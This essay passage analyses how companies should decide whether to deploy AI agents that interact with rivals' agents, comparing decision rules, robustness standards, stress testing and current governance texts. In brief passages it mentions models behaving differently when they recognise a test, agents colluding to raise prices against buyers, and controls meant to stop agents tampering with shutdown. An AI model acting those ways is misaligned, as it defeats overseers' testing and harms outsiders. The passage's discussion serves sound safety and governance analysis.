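Principals can agree most easily on questions where none of them benefits from a particular answer. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that principals have no reason to bargain over the rule that picks a result from the overlap between their sets of acceptable results, because each can adjust its set to suit whichever rule they use. They only need to use the same rule. An industry body could set it, along with message formats and what agents should do when they find that they are following different conventions.

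Verification is harder because reading a language model's prompt and weights, unlike reading a short program, cannot show what it will do, and companies are unlikely to share them. Verification can also come too late. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Some promises are easier to check because a breach shows up in later behaviour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on such promises, for example to disarm. The liability clause in the checking game is also easier to check because it depends on a record of the deal, not on access to the other company's agent.

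Developers could also rule out useful agreements by accident. In the desert example, the representatives have to treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. If a company forbids its agent to change the agent's goals without human approval, the agent might be unable to accept such terms when no human is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a narrow exception. A developer could reasonably hesitate, because the agent would have to judge for itself when the exception applies. Approving specific terms before deployment would avoid this problem, at least for situations the developer can foresee.

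An agreement that is safe for the companies may still harm other people. For example, two sellers who would otherwise charge 5 in a one-round pricing game could use programs that charge 7 whenever they recognise each other. This is a safe Pareto improvement for the sellers, but buyers lose more than the sellers gain. It is no longer a safe Pareto improvement if the buyers count as principals too, so a regulator reviewing such agreements needs to decide whose payoffs must not fall.

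## Choosing a standard for a deployment decision

A company that can easily remove the unsafe equilibrium should do so before it deploys an agent. Many companies will not have that option, and they must decide whether to deploy without knowing which equilibrium the agents will reach. Decision theory has several rules for such choices, and two companies that follow different rules can reach opposite decisions about the same pair of agents.

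### Four rules for one decision

Suppose a deal in the checking game is worth a net 8 to society if both agents check and −40 otherwise, because unchecked deals can harm outsiders. Not deploying is worth 0. These values are not part of the agents' payoffs, so the equilibria are the same as before. The company considers the two pure equilibria.

| | Both check | Both skip |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy** | 8 | −40 |
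| **Do not deploy** | 0 | 0 |

The *worst-case* rule, or maximin, ranks each option by its lowest value. That is −40 for deploying and 0 for not deploying, so the company does not deploy. The rule ignores probabilities, so evidence that the agents are likely to check cannot change the decision.

*Expected value* does use probabilities. If both agents check with probability p, deploying is worth

8p − 40(1 − p) = 48p − 40

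on average, which is positive only if p is above 5/6. At 1/3, the chance that a single learning population reaches both-check from a random start, the expected value is −24. Even the most favourable figure from those learning models, 79%, gives about −2. A mismatch costs 40 as well, so each agent has to be very reliable. If the two choose independently and are equally likely to check, each must do so more than 91% of the time.

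The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mix of the best and worst outcomes. With a weight of α on the best, deploying is worth 8α − 40(1 − α), so the company deploys if α is above 5/6. The formula is the same as for expected value, but α measures how optimistic the company is, so learning more about the agents need not change it. Setting α to 0 gives the worst-case rule. A developer who deploys simply because E-Nash returned "yes" is acting as if α were 1.

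The *least-regret* rule compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If the company deploys and the agents skip, it ends up 40 worse off than if it had stayed out. If it stays out and the agents would have checked, it misses a gain of 8. Deploying risks the larger regret, so the company stays out.

If an unchecked deal causes a loss of H instead of 40, the company deploys under every rule when the weight on the safe equilibrium is greater than H/(8 + H). The rules differ in where that weight comes from.

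| Rule | Weight on the safe equilibrium | Company deploys if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | Never deploys |
| Expected value, p = 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Least regret | 1/2 | 8 |
| Expected value, p = 0.79 | 0.79 | About 30 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | 0.9 | 72 |

A company that follows the worst-case rule does not deploy even if an unchecked deal would cost society only one cent. The least-regret rule can be less cautious than expected value. At a harm of 6, it favours deployment, while expected value at p = 1/3 does not.

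Least regret has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option the company would never choose can reverse its decision. Suppose the company also considers a bolder version of the agent, worth 50 if both agents check and −100 otherwise. The largest regrets are now 42 for the original agent, 50 for staying out and 100 for the bolder version, so the company should deploy the original agent instead of staying out.

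Expected value avoids these problems, but the company has to know p. If it knows only a range, it can cautiously use the lowest value. The learning models gave values of p from 26% to 79%, depending on where the agents started. The required probability is 83% at a harm of 40, which is above the whole range, and 20% at a harm of 2, which is below it, so in both cases the company can decide without settling on a single value. The choice of value matters only when the required probability falls within the range, and a cautious company then uses 26%. The worst-case rule is the special case of this approach in which the company knows so little that the range starts at zero.

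### The case for the worst case

Some economists defend the worst case as a guide to designing rules, even for designers who care about average results. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, make this argument and then argue against it. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the agents' actions into an outcome, such as an auction. An *information structure* describes what each agent knows about the facts and about the other agents' knowledge. Write W(M, I, b) for the designer's average payoff from mechanism M when the agents have information I and play equilibrium b. Then

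- the **guarantee** of M is the lowest W(M, I, b) over all information structures I and all equilibria b
- the **potential** of I is the highest W(M, I, b) over all mechanisms M and all equilibria b.

The designer knows how likely the underlying facts are, but not what the agents know about them or which equilibrium they will play. A platform that hosts other companies' AI agents could realistically face both uncertainties.

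If the agents are always willing to take part, no mechanism's guarantee can exceed the potential of any information structure. A guarantee that equals a potential is therefore the best possible guarantee. Being able to choose the equilibrium would not raise that figure, because the potential already assumes the best equilibrium. In such cases, the designer loses nothing in the hardest environment by using the worst-case standard.

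One of their examples resembles a negotiation between two commercial agents. A buyer always values an item at 10 more than the seller does, but the seller's value may be 0 or 15, and either agent may know more or less about which. The designer wants the trade to happen without subsidising it. In the best mechanism, each agent picks a number. Higher numbers make a trade more likely, but an agent that raises its number also moves the price in the other agent's favour. An agent that picks zero gets a price it can always accept, which is 15 for the seller and 10 for the buyer. Their formulas imply that this mechanism secures at least 78% of the possible gains on average, whatever the agents know and whichever equilibrium they play.

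Brooks and Du also hope that the search for good guarantees leads to simpler mechanisms. A mechanism optimal for one precise information structure may depend on elaborate side bets that fail when the agents know something slightly different. One with a high guarantee has to work without such details, so a designer can use it in different settings. The earlier paper *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* (Brooks and Du, 2024) places the approach between full and partial implementation. The approach considers every equilibrium, as full implementation does, but aims for the highest payoff the designer can guarantee instead of one prescribed outcome.

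The checking game's current guarantee is −40, because A and B both skipping the check is an equilibrium. The payment that makes A better off checking, whatever B does, raises the guarantee to 8, provided the payment only transfers money between parties.

### The case against it

The most obvious objection to judging a system by its worst case is that the worst case may not matter. Brooks and Du imagine one mechanism that always yields 1 and another that yields 2 except in a single information structure and equilibrium, where it yields 0. The first has the higher guarantee, but a designer might reasonably prefer the second if the bad case is far-fetched.

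The example is a good argument against worst-case reasoning when the possible loss is mild, but a much weaker one when the possible harm is serious. If the payoff in the bad case is 0, the second mechanism is better on average as long as that case has a probability below 1/2. If the payoff is −40, the probability must be below 1/42, or about 2.4%.

A guarantee can also be too low to be useful. If the seller's value in the trading example is 0 or 25 instead of 0 or 15, no mechanism can guarantee any gains, even though both agents know that trade would benefit them. Every mechanism that the agents would agree to use then guarantees zero, so the standard cannot help the designer choose between them. Yet if the seller knows the value and the buyer knows nothing, the usual textbook case, trade can still happen whenever the seller's value is low.

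Brooks and Du concede a related problem with their participation requirement, which is that every agent must have an action that can never leave it worse off than staying out. Suppose a shared project costs 1 and two agents each almost certainly value it at 0.8. Splitting the cost would nearly always benefit both. But if one agent takes its safe action and pays nothing, the other would have to pay 1 for something worth 0.8. Both taking their safe actions is therefore an equilibrium under any rules that meet this requirement, so the guarantee is zero even though the project should almost always go ahead.

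They also have no precise definition of simplicity, and no theory of when agents will find an equilibrium. The second gap matters for AI agents because a guarantee that covers all equilibria does not cover agents with mismatched strategies or an agent with a bug. Calling such a guarantee "worst case" in a safety assessment is therefore misleading.

They advise examining the environment that produces the worst result. If that environment is plausible, the guarantee deserves weight. If it isn't, the designer can exclude it, for example by assuming that agents know at least their own values, and recalculate the guarantee.

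### Severe but plausible scenarios

Bank supervisors have long had to make this kind of judgement. In a stress test, they ask whether a bank would still have enough capital after a "severe but plausible" shock, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling property prices. They choose a scenario harsher than an average year, which would be too easy a test, but milder than every borrower defaulting at once, which no bank could survive.

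An assessor of AI agents could do the same with equilibria. Both-skip clearly belongs in the test for the checking game, because it is risk-dominant and two cautious agents could reach it under ordinary conditions. In the repeated game, the assessor might leave out the equilibrium in which B skips every other round, since two agents are unlikely to arrive at it by accident. The assessor should also include some profiles that are not equilibria, such as a mismatch that lasts for the first hundred deals.

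The comparison with bank stress tests is limited because a supervisor can use a century of recessions to decide how severe a plausible one is, while there is almost no record of how agents from rival developers interact. The word "plausible" also gives the assessor a lot of discretion, and a company that wants to deploy has an incentive to call every bad equilibrium implausible. Banks do not choose the scenario for a supervisor's test, and it would be sensible not to let the company decide which equilibria are plausible. An assessor who excludes an equilibrium should at least publish the reason, so that others can check it against later evidence.

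### Conditions that favour each standard

Expected value treats one loss of 40 and forty losses of 1 as equally bad. This is reasonable if the people affected can recover and the company can compensate them, but less so if a single failure could ruin them. Expected value and the worst case also lead to more similar decisions when the possible harm is very large. If an unchecked deal costs 8,000, the agents must both check with a probability above 99.9% for expected value to favor deployment. Nobody has strong enough evidence about another company's language model agent to establish that, so a company that is honest about its uncertainty will stay out under either rule.

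**Evidence about selection.** If both agents check in 17 independent test runs out of 17, the company can be 95% confident that p is above 5/6. If the harm is 8,000, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Running this many tests is often affordable, but making them resemble deployment is harder, since predictions about language models rarely carry over to new versions, prompts or partners. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the International AI Safety Report 2026, says that models can alter their behaviour depending on context, which makes safety testing harder. If the agents checked because they recognised a test, even 3,000 runs without a failure would be little evidence of how they would behave in deployment.

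**Steering.** A company that can get every agent to follow its recommendation only needs to examine the best equilibrium, so it can use E-Nash and the price of stability. An industry body's advice is weaker but might still raise p. A company can account for this by measuring how many agents follow the advice. If p rose to 90%, for example, the expected value of a deal would rise to 3.2.

**Monitoring and withdrawal.** So far the decision has been all or nothing, but a company can often start, watch and stop. Suppose it plans N deals, and if the agents settle on skipping, it notices and withdraws after k of them. It gains 8N in the good case and loses 40k in the bad one. With p at 1/3, the expected value is

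(8N − 80k)/3,

which is positive if N is more than ten times k. A company that plans 1,000 deals can therefore justify deployment if it can withdraw within fewer than 100, even though the agents are twice as likely to settle on skipping as on checking. The calculation assumes that harm builds up deal by deal and stops when the company withdraws. If the first unchecked deal could cause a disaster, monitoring comes too late.

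**Changes by other developers.** Suppose that the other company updates its model every 200 deals, and that after each update the agents settle into an equilibrium again, with the same 1/3 chance that they check. If the company withdraws whenever they skip checking and tries again after the next update, gains from at most 200 deals are available to offset each loss. The company must therefore notice the problem within 20 deals instead of 100. Frequent updates also favour standards that do not depend on a forecast, such as a test of all equilibria, although that test must be repeated if an update changes what the other agent tends to pursue.

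The decision also depends on the value of not deploying. If the staff who currently handle the deals also skip checks, the present arrangement might be worth −10 per deal instead of 0. Expected value would then favour deployment when p is above 62.5%, rather than above 83%. If the present arrangement were worth −50, even the worst-case rule would favour deployment, because the system's worst equilibrium would be better than keeping the present arrangement.

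### Three deployments

In the auction for routing prompts that Trivedi and colleagues studied, a bad equilibrium only sends some prompts to a weaker model. Each loss is small, the platform sees every bid, and it can return to its old method overnight, so average welfare is a sensible measure. But a platform that followed the worst-case rule would reject the auction, because it guarantees only about 80% of the best possible welfare, while simply assigning each type of prompt to its best model yields 89%. The platform would probably lose welfare by rejecting it, since the auction beat that simpler method even in the most harmful equilibrium that the researchers' program found.

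The platform should run the auction, watch the results and test the safety of the answers separately. For sudden failures, it could use automatic circuit breakers, an idea Hammond and colleagues take from financial markets, where trading halts when prices move too sharply.

*A negotiation between companies' agents.* This is the checking game. The harm from a bad deal may be serious but is usually bounded, there is little good evidence about which equilibrium the agents will reach, and the other company can change its model without notice. The company deploying the agent doesn't have the probability it would need to calculate an expected value. A strict worst-case rule would keep its agent out of almost every negotiation, because the other side could always behave badly.

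A test of severe but plausible equilibria is more suitable, and the agents fail it as long as both skipping checks remains an equilibrium. The company's best response is to remove this equilibrium by adding a liability clause to the contract. The agents could still skip checks by mistake. If each does so in 1% of deals, both check in 98% of them and the expected value is about 7. If the partner refuses to change the contract, the company can still limit the number and size of deals until it has seen how the two agents behave.

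*Agents acting on critical infrastructure.* Suppose several operators each use an agent to balance supply and demand on a shared power grid. An unsafe pattern could black out a region before anyone noticed, and the operators could not undo the damage to hospitals or their patients. A bad equilibrium should therefore count in full, however unlikely it seems. Passing A-Nash is necessary but not sufficient, because two agents that follow different safe conventions could also cause a blackout.

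The operators should therefore put limits outside the agents, for instance on how much power any agent can switch within a minute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar measures, including preset caps on how far a failure can spread and shutdown controls that the agent cannot tamper with. Such limits reduce H, and an engineer can often verify the reduction by examining the equipment, whereas raising p depends on predicting software that another company controls. If the operators cannot bound the harm, they should not let the agents act without human approval, unless the present system is even more dangerous.

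### What researchers recommend

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents with varied partners and developing evaluations for groups of agents as well as single ones. They note that developers may need to coordinate these tests because their agents could meet after deployment, but that commercial secrecy could hinder coordination. They suggest that governments could help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

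Several of their other proposals would improve the conditions just described. Agent IDs would help a company identify the agents it deals with, and tools for undoing an agent's actions would reduce the harm from its mistakes. Records of which products depend on which models would show where one update could change many agents at once. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build infrastructure that makes agents more useful, such as communication protocols, but to provide too little incident reporting and monitoring. They see a role for governments in providing more of both.

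They also discuss liability, which affects whether a company will count harm to outsiders at all. A court may find that neither the developer nor the user of an agent is liable if neither could reasonably have expected the harm. When several agents cause harm together, it may also be unclear how to divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which already exists in law, is one answer to the second problem. It lets the injured party recover the full amount from any of those responsible, which would give each company a reason to care about the equilibrium as a whole.

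These governance recommendations would produce better evidence, but they do not specify how to judge a system with both a safe and an unsafe equilibrium.

### What current rules require

The most detailed current rules on the subject are in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. Providers can also show compliance in other ways. The chairs who led the drafting say in a statement on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they wrote the safety chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations it covers. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin in August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

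The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion, mis-coordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that could create systemic risk, and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of that risk. Providers have to take these into account when they identify a model's risks. But the chapter names only four risks that every provider must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harm from interaction between ordinary commercial agents is not one of them, so a provider would have to assess it only after identifying it as a systemic risk.

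The chapter combines elements of several decision rules. Providers estimate the probability and severity of harm, as in an expected-value calculation. They then add a safety margin for assessment errors and safeguard failures, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The introduction also endorses the precautionary principle where evidence is incomplete. This approach is compatible with testing severe but plausible equilibria, but the chapter does not mention equilibria or specify which of several stable patterns providers should assess.

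It also does not require a joint test with another developer's agents, but tests must match how the provider expects people to use the model, including its tools. One could argue that a model meant for negotiation should therefore be tested against realistic opponents, though the text does not state this.

The chapter has a similar gap on updates. A provider that deliberately changes its own model must complete a new assessment before releasing the change if the old justification no longer holds. The listed reasons for a new assessment do not include an update to someone else's model. A general provision about developments that make the old assessment materially inaccurate could cover such an update, but only if the provider finds out about it.

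The Singapore Consensus, a non-binding statement by researchers and officials, advises deployers to test how agents interact and asks developers to examine how errors could spread and build up across a system. It also recommends continuous monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports, and the ability to reverse an agent's actions as well as stop it. These are useful conditions for a gradual deployment, but they are harder to meet when the agents belong to different companies. A's company can stop A but may not be able to reverse a payment that B's company has already spent.

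Its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and it acknowledges that governing multi-agent systems is a pressing challenge. Both agents in the checking game can skip without being any of these, so the controls may not prevent that outcome.

The Consensus gives several examples of company practice. Anthropic limits how far its agents can delegate tasks and how many can run in one session, and it has discussed the risk that agents persuade one another. Microsoft has tested large networks of agents and found risks that appear only at the network level, such as false information that grows as it spreads. Tencent isolates agents so that a failure in one does not reach others on the same machine. As the Consensus describes them, these measures mainly contain attacks and errors. None of its examples under multi-agent stability explicitly requires testing with a competitor's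 agents or provides a rule for weighing a safe equilibrium against an unsafe one. Companies may do more in their own safety frameworks than these examples show.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not fill the gap, because it aims to summarise evidence for policymakers. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), an Australian government page since updated. The report does give a reason not to leave the choice of standard to each company. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, it says risk management varies widely between leading AI companies and mentions the argument that developers' incentives do not favour thorough assessment.

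Public institutes may be better able to run the missing tests. An international network of them has already held joint exercises on testing AI agents, although Britain's AI Security Institute describes such testing as still in its early stages. An institute could hold agents from several developers and run them together without showing any company another's prompts or weights. It could also choose the scenarios, as a bank supervisor does, and repeat the tests whenever a developer released a new version.
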